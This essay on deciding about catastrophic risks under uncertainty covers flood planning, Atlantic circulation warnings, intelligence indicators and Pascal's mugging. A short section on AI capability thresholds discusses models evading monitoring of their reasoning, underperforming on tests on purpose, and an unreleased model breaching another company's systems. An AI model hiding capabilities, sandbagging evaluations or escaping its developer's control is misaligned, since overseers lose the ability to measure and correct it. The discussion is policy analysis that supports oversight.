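| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
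| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | passes the load-bearing rule in an existential scenario |

The capabilities ranked in a similar order under most of the rules, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top almost every time. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios and containing deployment rose to 32%, the highest figure. This suggests that coordination helps a little in many crises and that containment is decisive in a smaller number.

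Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this pattern holds, a government could act before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. The similar rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rules overlap. Four of the five accept a capability that helps "at least partly", so a capability that raters consider somewhat helpful in most scenarios will tend to do well under all four. The fifth, the decisive-only rule, requires more and gives a different order. A fairer test would include more rules with different definitions of success.

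In any case, the sample can show very little. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of using a panel of outside experts. Any of the 52 unrated capabilities could belong at the top. With about 28 scenarios, 4% means one scenario and 32% means nine, so a single changed rating moves a result by almost four percentage points. Only seven scenarios count as existential, and among those a single changed rating moves a result by 14 points. Two ratings are also too few to show whether experts would agree. Mengesha and colleagues rightly present the results as an illustration of the method and treat the specific ranking as tentative.

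In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of them might fail. If a larger study confirms this result, buying capabilities one at a time from the top of a ranked list could achieve almost nothing until the set was complete. The ratings don't reflect this, because raters assumed that the capabilities needed later in the response were already in place. For such scenarios, it would make more sense to compare whole packages of measures, as the Bureau of Reclamation did with its rules for the river.

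Some steps take little enough effort to be worth taking even on this evidence. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would work in an emergency. They consider the National Capabilities Assessment the UK's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, since the risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. They also found no body responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would require across departments.

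Deciding on containment is harder because it may require new legal powers and technical systems that take years to build. The pilot indicates that a government might need these capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues deliberately did not say when it should start paying for them.

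## Setting warning signs and triggers for action

A government that knows which measures it needs must still decide when to adopt them. It can sometimes put off a measure, such as an expensive new flood barrier or a legal power to shut down AI systems, until there is a sign that the danger is getting closer. In that case, it doesn't have to give the catastrophe hypothesis a permanent rank.

To monitor a hypothesis this way, an agency chooses something it can observe, the value at which it will act, the action it will take, and a date for reviewing these choices. For mirror bacteria, the sign might be a working mirror-image ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins), and the response might be a ban on combining it with other mirror-image parts. Choosing the response early helps because people find it hard to agree once money or reputations are at stake. Mengesha and colleagues point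 out that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as has happened in climate negotiations.

### When waiting is safe

Waiting is safe only if

time from sign to harm > detection delay + response time

Suppose a fungus that kills wheat appears in a neighbouring country and would take 24 months to spread across the border. Surveys would find it within 6 months, and farmers would need another 12 to switch to a resistant variety. Now suppose a new virus would overwhelm hospitals 3 months after the first cluster of cases. Doctors would need 2 months to recognise it, and a factory would need 6 to start making a treatment.

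| Danger | Sign to harm | Detection | Response | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat fungus | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months to spare |
| Virus | 3 months | 2 months | 6 months | 5 months short |

The ministry can wait for a warning sign before acting on the fungus, but not on the virus. Even if doctors recognised the virus on the first day, the factory would be three months late, so faster detection alone would not help. The ministry has to do part of the work beforehand, for instance by keeping a factory ready to start within a month.

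The condition requires three durations but no probability for the catastrophe. When the durations are uncertain, an agency should compare the shortest plausible warning time with the longest plausible delays. If the fungus might arrive in 15 months instead of 24, waiting is no longer safe.

### Adaptive pathways

Water managers have developed this idea into a planning method. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013), planners draw possible measures as lines on a kind of metro map. Each line ends at an "adaptation tipping point", where the measure no longer meets its objectives. A dike reaches this point when the sea has risen too far for it to provide the required protection, even in perfect condition. Planners have to switch to another line before then. The date of a tipping point varies between scenarios, and a rough estimate, such as 40 to 60 years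 from now, is enough.

Planners count back from the tipping point to find the latest safe moment for a decision, as in the earlier example of a port's sea barrier, and they need signs that appear before then. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, look for signs that are measurable, timely, reliable and convincing to the people who must act. These qualities can conflict. An acceleration should be detectable sooner in global sea level than in measurements on the Dutch coast, where the trend is harder to distinguish from natural variation, but a minister may find flood damage at home more convincing. Storm-surge barriers offer a compromise. Alarms that a barrier may have to close are more frequent than actual closures, so a trend should appear earlier in the alarms.

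London's flood defences show how such a plan works over time. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency's review of a plan first published in 2012, tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of times the Thames Barrier closes. The agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings forward the dates for raising the defences but keeps the planned heights.

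The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the results of the first full review.

| Step | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline after review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option operating | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |

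The agency made the decision date for the barrier ten years earlier because it concluded that planning, approval and construction would take 30 years instead of 20. The date by which the chosen option must be operating did not change. The agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream work from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Monitoring the sea alone would not have revealed that either task needed more time. With a deadline of 2040, planning for the downstream work has to start between 2025 and 2030 at the latest, even before allowing for construction.

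The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier, including upgrading it, adding flood storage, and building a new barrier at either of two sites downstream. Four of the seven have a very similar balance of costs and benefits, which is a good reason not to choose yet. But until it chooses, the agency needs rights to land for every option, and land along the estuary is in high demand. The agency expects to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120, whichever option it chooses.

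The plan meets the waiting condition as long as the sea rises fairly steadily. Between 1990 and 2018 it rose by 3.6 millimetres a year in the estuary. At that rate it would rise about 11 centimetres in the 30 years between decision and operation. At 2 centimetres a year it would rise 60 centimetres, which is the most the agency intends to add to any downstream defence in the first stage. The agency allows for some acceleration by planning with the highest rate in the UK's 2018 climate projections. It is harder to establish whether adaptive plans do better than fixed ones because, as Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledged in 2013, nobody can prove a planning method with a single plan unless a competing plan runs alongside it.

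### A collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Some dangers may develop with little visible change and then arrive suddenly. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. If it collapsed, northern Europe would cool sharply. Its average strength might give little warning, so researchers look for warning signs in its fluctuations.

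A system close to a tipping point usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model of this is

dX = −α(X − μ)dt + σdB

where X is the strength of the circulation, μ is its normal strength, α is the speed of recovery, and σdB stands for random disturbances such as weather. In this model

variance = σ²/(2α)

autocorrelation = e^(−αΔt)

where autocorrelation is the correlation between one measurement and the next, and Δt is the time between them. If α falls from 0.2 to 0.1 a month, the variance doubles and the correlation between successive months rises from 0.82 to 0.90. An analyst who sees both increase may suspect that a tipping point is approaching.

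Scientists have measured the Atlantic's overturning circulation continuously only since 2004. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) therefore used sea surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic between 1870 and 2020, adjusted for global warming. The variance and autocorrelation of this record had both risen. A model fitted to the record gave a 95% confidence range of 2037 to 2109 for when the circulation would reach its tipping point. The preprint, three months earlier, had given 2034 to 2128. The IPCC had judged a collapse this century very unlikely, with medium confidence.

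Even if the model is right, the warning is usable only for a limited time. In the fitted model, the approach to the tipping point takes 133 years. If each estimate uses 50 years of data, analysts can reliably detect a rise in variance starting about 59 years before the tipping point. The signal stops being useful about 20 years before the tipping point, because a random fluctuation would probably cause the collapse before analysts could collect another 50 years of data.

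The dates also depend on the temperature record reflecting the circulation well, and on the circulation moving steadily towards a single tipping point of a particular kind. Critics have questioned these assumptions. In *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Chen and Tung (2023) examined a similar warning that Niklas Boers published in 2021 and found that it depended on variance rising from low values in the early decades, when much of the ocean had no observations. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used different data, so the objection doesn't automatically apply to them, but anyone who uses a record that begins in the 19th century has to answer it.

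A climate model allows a cleaner test because researchers can check whether the signals appear before a collapse they know will happen. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the statistical signals depended on which years they analysed. Their 2023 preprint, *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, reports that variance and autocorrelation declined over longer periods as the collapse approached. They proposed monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, and concluded from reconstructions of the present ocean that the circulation is on its way to tipping. So doubts about the statistical signals are not evidence that the circulation is safe.

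More recent work makes it harder to say what a warning signal would mean. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, Lohmann (2025) uses a simple model in which water sinks in two northern regions, and the flow to one can stop while the other continues. Early-warning statistics don't easily distinguish this partial collapse from a full one. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) finds in another simple model that standard signals give false alarms when tipping depends on how fast conditions change. Under rapid change, a clear signal may also appear only long after the point of no return, according to Lohmann (2026) in *Predicting tipping points*.

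The right threshold also depends on how fast conditions change. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide slowly in a climate model, by 0.5 parts per million a year, and the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) remained stable up to 5.5°C of global warming. When carbon dioxide rose faster, the circulation collapsed at about 2°C. A government that planned to act at a fixed temperature could therefore act too late, and would do better to limit the rate of warming as well.

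Probably none of these signals meets the waiting condition. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014), a model study, found up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that scientists need 29 to 67 years of direct measurements just to detect a decline, which means waiting until sometime between 2033 and 2071. In October 2026, *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* still described the measured decline as only marginally significant.

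Once the circulation passes its threshold, a collapse might take 15 to 300 years, according to a survey cited in *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points*. Three centuries would give farmers time to change crops, but 15 years might not be long enough to confirm that a collapse had begun. To prevent a collapse, governments would have to detect the danger and slow the warming before the circulation passed the threshold, so they can't wait for a statistical signal before cutting emissions. Lohmann thinks such signals can still count as one line of evidence if they agree with theory, physical understanding and realistic models.

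### Signs of a surprise attack

To watch for an attack, intelligence agencies list what an enemy would probably have to do first, such as cancelling leave, moving ammunition forward or evacuating diplomats' families. Analysts write the list in quiet times and check it regularly, which makes the signs harder to explain away when they appear.

Analysts can still explain warning signs away, as Israel's military intelligence did before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. Israel relied on reservists, and its plans assumed about 48 hours' warning to mobilise them. In the preceding days, Egyptian and Syrian troops massed at the front and Soviet advisers' families flew home. Israeli analysts saw many of these signs but interpreted the Egyptian movements as an exercise, because they believed Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. A firm warning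 from a well-placed source arrived in the early hours of 6 October, and the attack began at about two that afternoon, so Israel had less than 12 hours to mobilise instead of the planned 48.

An earlier false alarm had made the signs less convincing. Israel had raised its readiness that spring, at considerable expense, and no attack had come. Egypt had also repeatedly mobilised and held exercises, so preparations for war looked routine.

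An agency that lowers its threshold for sounding the alarm misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Suppose a sensitive threshold would catch 90% of attacks and give a false alarm in 5% of quiet months, or about six a decade. A stricter one would catch 60% and give a false alarm in 1% of quiet months, or about one a decade. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given month, M the extra harm if the alarm fails, and C the cost of a false alarm. The sensitive threshold is better if

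0.30 × p × M > 0.04 × C

approximately. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the sensitive threshold is better whenever p is above about 1 in 7,500. However, the formula assumes that the government keeps responding to alarms, which is less likely after the sixth false one.

A list of warning signs can also prompt alarming reports from people who see no threat. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was planning a nuclear attack. These included lights burning late in government offices and rising payments to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, officers who did not believe in the threat reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

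### Capability thresholds for AI

AI developers use triggers in what they call if-then commitments, which are promises to apply specified safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Jackson and colleagues report that companies have since published frameworks for managing severe risks. In theory this avoids the argument about probabilities, because a developer only has to notice when a model can help make a bioweapon, not predict when that will happen.

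OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides biological and chemical capabilities into three tiers. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches the top tier if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of one without human help. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to release the model until further safeguards reduce it. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. Those conditions can then be monitored as warning signs.

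Mengesha and colleagues note that thresholds differ substantially between developers. Anthropic's 2025 threshold, for example, was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that helped a novice make a toxin but not spread it might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. When thresholds differ, the more cautious company may have to delay a product while a rival releases a similar one. Mengesha and colleagues warn that without outside verification and enforcement, companies tend to abandon voluntary restraint under commercial pressure. They want governments to be able to harmonise the thresholds and check whether developers have crossed them.

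Checking whether a model has crossed a threshold is difficult because a low test score is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. Users may get more out of the model later with better tools or instructions, so OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A high score isn't conclusive either, because the tests measure stand-ins for the real danger. OpenAI therefore sometimes treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to the model Claude Opus 4 before establishing that they were necessary.

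The practice accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed crossings. That is sensible when the response is a filter that blocks some questions about viruses, but much harder to sustain when the response is to stop training. The practice also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model scores near-perfectly on a test, the developer can never rule out a crossing, and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

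There seem to be no published figures from 2026 for how often tests miss a crossing. To calculate a miss rate, researchers would need an independent way to know which models had crossed. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues wrote that there was no reliable way to confirm a crossing. The breach of Hugging Face's systems by an unreleased OpenAI model that summer is more direct evidence of a gap, although one incident can't establish a rate. It also shows that tests run just before release would come too late to prevent some harms, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

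When developers test for loss of control, the capability they are measuring can interfere with the measurement. OpenAI's middle tier for this risk covers models that can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests, including monitoring of their written reasoning. A developer that waits for clear proof of this ability is relying on the model to fail at hiding it. It would be safer to trigger the strongest safeguards earlier, for example when a model first underperforms on a test without being told to.

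### Dangers without a usable sign

Some dangers give no early sign. If a collider could make a black hole that grew fast enough to destroy the Earth, watching for one would be useless because physicists could not stop it once it appeared. The decision whether to run the experiment has to be made beforehand, using evidence such as the survival of old white dwarfs. More generally, Haasnoot and colleagues note that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal than gradual ones.

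Other signs appear too late for one response but in time for another. A violent eruption on the Sun can reach the Earth in less than a day and damage electricity grids, while a large replacement transformer can take more than a year to arrive. A grid operator that sees the eruption is far too late to order spares, but with a rehearsed plan it can still change how it runs the network within hours. An agency should therefore apply the waiting condition to each response separately, and buy in advance whatever it couldn't obtain in time.

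If an adversary can hide the signs, the agency should look for preparations that are hard to conceal or fake. A government can disguise the purpose of a troop movement more easily than it can hide 100,000 soldiers. A small group making a virus may not need such visible preparations, and an AI model that performs below its ability on a test may leave no outward trace. In such cases, the agency can fund better detection or take precautions without waiting for a sign. Keeping the hypothesis on a watch list without doing either amounts to setting it aside.

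## The objection that possible catastrophes are unlimited

Every method described so far starts from a list of hypotheses. A critic can object that the list has no natural end, because anyone can invent another catastrophe in a minute. An agency compares its top hypothesis only with the others that somebody happened to write down, so the critic concludes that the agency has no good reason to rank that hypothesis above all other possible catastrophes.

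Triage can be reasonable even when the possibilities are unlimited. A cough has unlimited possible causes, including poisons that no chemist has made yet, but doctors still have good reason to check for pneumonia first. The critic must also show that the unlisted catastrophes deserve as much attention as the listed ones, or that they make comparison impossible.

### Arguments from mere possibility

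In a mere possibility argument, the conclusion about what to do rests only on the fact that something could happen. Hansson described a negative and a positive version. In the negative version, action A can lead to B, B would be bad, and so nobody should do A. The positive version is the same except that B would be good, and so somebody should do A.

Some of these arguments are sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, points it at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to believe the pistol is loaded, but the possibility is reason enough to stop him. He loses nothing by stopping, and there is no comparable possibility that would be a reason to pull the trigger.

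For most decisions, however, people can construct unlimited arguments of this kind on both sides. Almost any action or failure to act could start a quarrel that grows into a war. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all natural water into more of itself and end life on Earth. Chemists soon showed that it did not exist. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson points out that people could have told many other chemical doomsday stories. A new chemical might also destroy the ozone layer, but a ban on making new chemicals would end the development of new medicines.

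Nobody can consider every possibility, so people tend to consider those they have heard about. If only one side of a dispute has money or passion, the public hears mostly the possibilities that side raises. Precautions can also remain after the reasons for them are gone. In the early 1980s many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but as of 2020 many countries still had one.

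### Hansson's two tests

Hansson proposed two tests for deciding which mere possibility arguments deserve a closer look. Both involve searching for a rival possibility that would cancel the original one.

| | Alternative effects | Alternative causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original argument | A can lead to B, which is bad, so avoid A | A can lead to B, which is bad, so avoid A |
| Rival possibility | A could just as plausibly lead to B′, which is good | Without A, B′ could just as plausibly happen, and B′ is bad |
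| Stakes | Achieving B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B | Avoiding B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B |
| Result | The argument against A fails | The argument against A fails |

Hansson's own versions conclude that somebody should do A. He concedes in a note that this is too strong when the stakes are equal, because the rival argument then only cancels the original. The tests also work in reverse, against arguments for doing A because it might bring some great benefit.

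Hansson's examples come from nanotechnology. Critics feared implants that would control people's behaviour, but similar implants might restore movement and sensation to disabled people. Critics also feared insect-sized flying robots that armies could use as weapons. A defender can reply that governments could use the robots to gather intelligence, and may be less likely to go to war if they know more about one another. The critic can answer that terrorists might use the robots, and the defender can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open, but the test is still useful because it makes both sides state their assumptions.

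The test of alternative causes weakens the fear of a "nano divide", a growing gap between people with and without nanotechnology. Any useful new technology could widen such a gap, including those that would be funded in nanotechnology's place. The test also weakens a popular argument for nanotechnology, that it might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater. Biotechnology might do so instead, so the argument supports research in general.

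An analyst has to check the scientific evidence before treating a possible harm as no better supported than its opposite. Studies have found no difference in autism between people who received the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella and people who didn't, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism by which the vaccine could cause autism, as some activists say it could. Given this evidence, the remaining possibility that the vaccine causes autism is no better supported than the possibility that it prevents autism, or that strawberry ice cream causes it.

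A small scientific error can make a test give the wrong answer. Hansson says a major reason to dismiss the fear of the Large Hadron Collider is that cosmic rays already strike the Earth with at least as much energy. This is a test of alternative causes, since cosmic rays arrive whether or not the collider runs. But the products of cosmic-ray collisions move much faster than those from the collider, so the two cases are not equivalent, and the dismissal has to rest on the survival of old white dwarfs instead.

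The tests avoid numerical probabilities but still require comparisons of probability. Hansson says that the plausibility condition is also met when nobody can tell which of the two possibilities is more plausible, so the condition does not require measuring their probabilities. To survive the tests, however, a hypothesis must be more plausible than its rivals or have more at stake, and judging it more plausible means judging it more probable, even without a number. Writing out a causal pathway is one way to support that judgement.

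### Mirror bacteria under both tests

The warning about mirror bacteria is a good test case because nobody has made these bacteria, and the argument against making them is largely about what could happen.

Under the test of alternative effects, a defender has to find a benefit as plausible and important as the harm. A mirror bacterium might make mirror-image drugs cheaply, but cheaper drugs matter less than avoiding a catastrophe that could kill many millions of people. A defender might instead imagine a mirror alga that halts global warming by absorbing carbon dioxide, since hardly anything in the sea could eat it. That benefit might be important enough, but the alga would have to spread unchecked without ruining the ocean's food supply. Unchecked spread is also what makes an escaped mirror bacterium dangerous, so the benefit seems less plausible than the harm because it requires the further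 condition that the food supply survives.

Under the test of alternative causes, the defender must show that an equally bad outcome is just as plausible if nobody builds a mirror bacterium. Nobody has ever found one in nature, so a mirror epidemic is very unlikely to begin by itself. Taken literally, though, Hansson's form of the test lets the defender substitute another disaster, such as a pandemic caused by an ordinary engineered virus, which may be just as plausible and as bad. This should not count as a defeat, because building mirror bacteria would add a new danger without removing the danger from the virus.

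The test must therefore also require that doing A would make B′ less likely. Similarly, the test of alternative effects must require that B′ would be hard to achieve without A. Many mirror-image drugs fail this condition too, since chemists can make them without a living cell. With both conditions added, the argument against building mirror bacteria still holds.

An argument for banning all research on mirror-image molecules is weaker. The research could help somebody build a mirror cell, but it could also lead to drugs that people could not get any other way. Symmetry doesn't settle how far to restrict it.

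Hansson mentions three signs that a surviving argument is serious: novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex, balanced systems. Mirror bacteria show all three. An analyst can check for these signs without estimating a probability, but they indicate great influence as much as danger. Antibiotics were new, spread around the world and disturbed microbial communities. They have bred resistant bacteria, but they have also saved an enormous number of lives. The signs are therefore more useful for choosing what to investigate than what to ban.

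### Precaution against precaution

Some versions of the precautionary principle treat the mere possibility of harm as enough to justify a ban. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined a "catastrophe principle", which forbids anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe. He argued that the principle defeats itself, because the ban could possibly cause a catastrophe too. For example, a government might ban fossil fuels overnight because burning them could end civilisation. The ban could cause a depression, which could lead to a nuclear war, so the principle also forbids the ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists paralysis among the common complaints about such principles, along with the charges that they are unscientific and encourage irrational fear.

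Manson's argument is decisive against bans that require only a mere possibility of catastrophe, but it doesn't apply to principles that require more. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one such principle in 2006, and Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, note that philosophers increasingly defend principles of this type for possible catastrophes. Gardiner would use the worst-case rule, also called maximin, only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and cannot accept some possible outcomes of the other options. The outcomes under consideration must also be realistic.

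A ban on building mirror bacteria fits these conditions fairly well, because people would lose little from it. The rule gives no clear answer about solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by means such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, because unacceptable outcomes are possible with or without it.

The realism condition is the main safeguard against invented catastrophes, but it still requires a judgement about probability, since calling an outcome realistic means judging that it is not too improbable. A pathway with several demonstrated steps and no known block can support that judgement without a numerical estimate. Even so, two people can disagree about how probable an outcome must be to count as realistic.

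*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for favouring a worst-case rule. A person may want to decide pessimistically because sharp probabilities are missing, or may want to give extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. If researchers later find a credible probability for a hypothesis, only the second reason still supports pessimism. A minister who relies on the rule should therefore say which reason applies.

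Making precaution less absolute also causes difficulties. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that unless the principle has a proviso that tolerates some catastrophic risk, any increase in that risk, however tiny, could outweigh any benefit. It then proves that each of two such provisos conflicts with a condition that a good rule should meet. A rule that ignores increases below one in a million illustrates the difficulty. A thousand projects could each add slightly less than that and together raise the risk by almost 1 in 1,000.

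The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that precaution conflicts with other plausible requirements on choice. Defenders answered that his results did not apply under deep uncertainty or when people cannot compare the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the results to both cases. Precaution can still be a sensible attitude, but an agency can't expect it to provide a consistent rule for every trade-off.

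### When expected loss is infinite

An unlimited list can also break the arithmetic of expected loss. Suppose hypothesis number i has a probability of 1/2^i and would kill 3^i people. The first has a probability of 1/2 and kills 3 people, the next has a probability of 1/4 and kills 9, and so on. The probabilities add up to 1, but the expected deaths are

3/2 + 9/4 + 27/8 + …

Each term is 1.5 times the previous one, so the sum grows without limit. It is about 170 after 10 hypotheses, 10,000 after 20 and 575,000 after 30. As in Weitzman's dismal theorem, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. Expected loss is therefore infinite with or without a measure that halves every death toll, so it can't be used to rank that measure above doing nothing.

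A single hypothesis can cause similar trouble if somebody can choose the stakes. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original thought experiment, as the EA Forum describes it, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned this into a dialogue, in which a mugger tells the philosopher Pascal that he has magical powers and will reward him for handing over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values the wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected reward is 100 happy days, and Pascal hands it over.

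The mugger's offer is finite, so Pascal can't escape by refusing to deal with infinities. He could name a lower probability, but the mugger can raise the offer and remind him that everyone is fallible. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts have made mistakes too, so a decision based on their exact probabilities may still be a decision under uncertainty. A campaigner could use the mugger's method on a ministry, claiming a larger death toll each time an official names a smaller probability.

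One reply is to put a limit on losses. If no catastrophe can kill more than the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the infinite sum above shrinks to about 17,600 expected deaths. If future generations also count and the limit is 10 quadrillion lives, the sum is about 3.1 million. The total therefore depends heavily on whose lives count. Choosing the limit requires no probabilities, but calculating the total still requires one for every hypothesis on the list.

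A high limit does not stop every mugger either. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of losing 10 quadrillion lives still amounts to one expected death, which many governments would pay millions of dollars to prevent. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a mugging without magic, using plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* describes the economist Robin Hanson's "leverage penalty" as a response to Yudkowsky's version. Under this penalty, a claim to be able to decide the fate of vast numbers of people starts with a correspondingly low probability, because few people can be in that position. Dividing each probability in the sum by its death toll reduces the expected deaths to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one death in total.

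This reply uses probabilities openly, and Yudkowsky objected that it could penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to take into account. Some people do have such influence. During the Cold War, a few officials controlled enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people, and evidence of this was easy to find. The penalty is a reasonable response to a stranger's unsupported claim, but a poor one to a laboratory that has published most of the steps needed to make a dangerous organism.

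Pascal might also allow for errors in his own calculation, an idea that Russell (2022) explores in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. This alone can make the problem worse. If the true probability is equally likely to be 1,000 times higher or lower than Pascal's estimate, the average is about 500 times the estimate. Allowing for error protects him only if he tends to overestimate. That is plausible for an agency that picks the largest of thousands of rough estimates, since the largest is more likely than most to be inflated.

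### Equal weights

The hypotheses on an infinite list cannot all be given the same probability, even if nobody can tell which are likelier. If they all had the same positive probability, however small, the total would exceed 1, and if they all had probability zero, the total would be zero.

On a short list, an analyst can give every possibility equal weight, but the result depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. Splitting an entry in two gives it twice the weight of any other entry. A similar problem can arise without any splitting. Suppose the number of cases in a new epidemic doubles every 1 to 10 days, and officials want the chance that it doubles in less than 2. If every doubling time from 1 to 10 days is equally likely, the chance is 1/9, or about 11%. But it is just as natural to describe the epidemic by its speed, from 0.1 to 1 doubling a day. If every speed in that range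 is equally likely, the chance is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%.

Many philosophers have concluded that equal weighting has no place in rational belief, but Hilary Greaves thinks this goes too far. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to be tossed should surely expect heads and tails equally, and researchers make a similar assumption when they interpret medical trials. An agency can use equal weights more safely if it tries several reasonable ways of dividing the possibilities. If a treatment for the epidemic is worth buying at any chance above 5%, both calculations support buying it. If it is worth buying only above 30%, the choice depends on how the possibilities are described, and the officials need case counts instead.

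### Where symmetry stops working

Greaves is mainly concerned that everything people do has unforeseeable consequences. Helping an old lady across the road might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the next century. But for every story in which helping her does so, there is an exact counterpart in which not helping her does. Nobody has any reason to find either story more plausible, so the two cancel out in the act's expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. It covers most invented catastrophes, and it supports Hansson in setting aside the possibility that an ordinary act will start a war.

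Complex cluelessness arises when there are real but different reasons on each side, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be harmful, and others that it would be beneficial. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to suppose that they cancel out, or that each side is 50% likely to be right just because the question is unsettled.

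Solar radiation management is probably a case of complex cluelessness. It could slow warming, which might keep the Atlantic circulation from collapsing. It could also disturb rainfall over farmland, and if a war interrupted it, much of the warming it had prevented could return within years. Each concern has its own mechanism and evidence. An agency that treated the dangers of using it and of not using it as equal would be ignoring that evidence, so it should investigate the proposal instead of setting either danger aside.

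Some philosophers also use symmetry against Pascal's mugger. For every being who would reward Pascal for paying, there could be another who would reward him for refusing. But Bostrom's mugger says that his word must count for at least a little. If it makes the reward for paying more likely than the reward for refusing by 1 in 10 quadrillion, an offer of 1,000 quadrillion days still adds an expected 100 days. The symmetry argument therefore works only if the remaining difference in probability, multiplied by the stakes, is small compared with the effects people can foresee.

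### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* deals with catastrophes that, unlike those discussed so far, nobody has imagined. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. The planners had no idea that their choice would affect the climate, so they missed one of the best reasons to choose hydropower.

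One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, labelled "something else", to the list and give it a probability. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because defining it would require the complete set of possibilities, which the planner lacks. They accept a more modest version that stands for whatever the planner suspects is missing. This version adds a column to the decision table, with an entry for every option.

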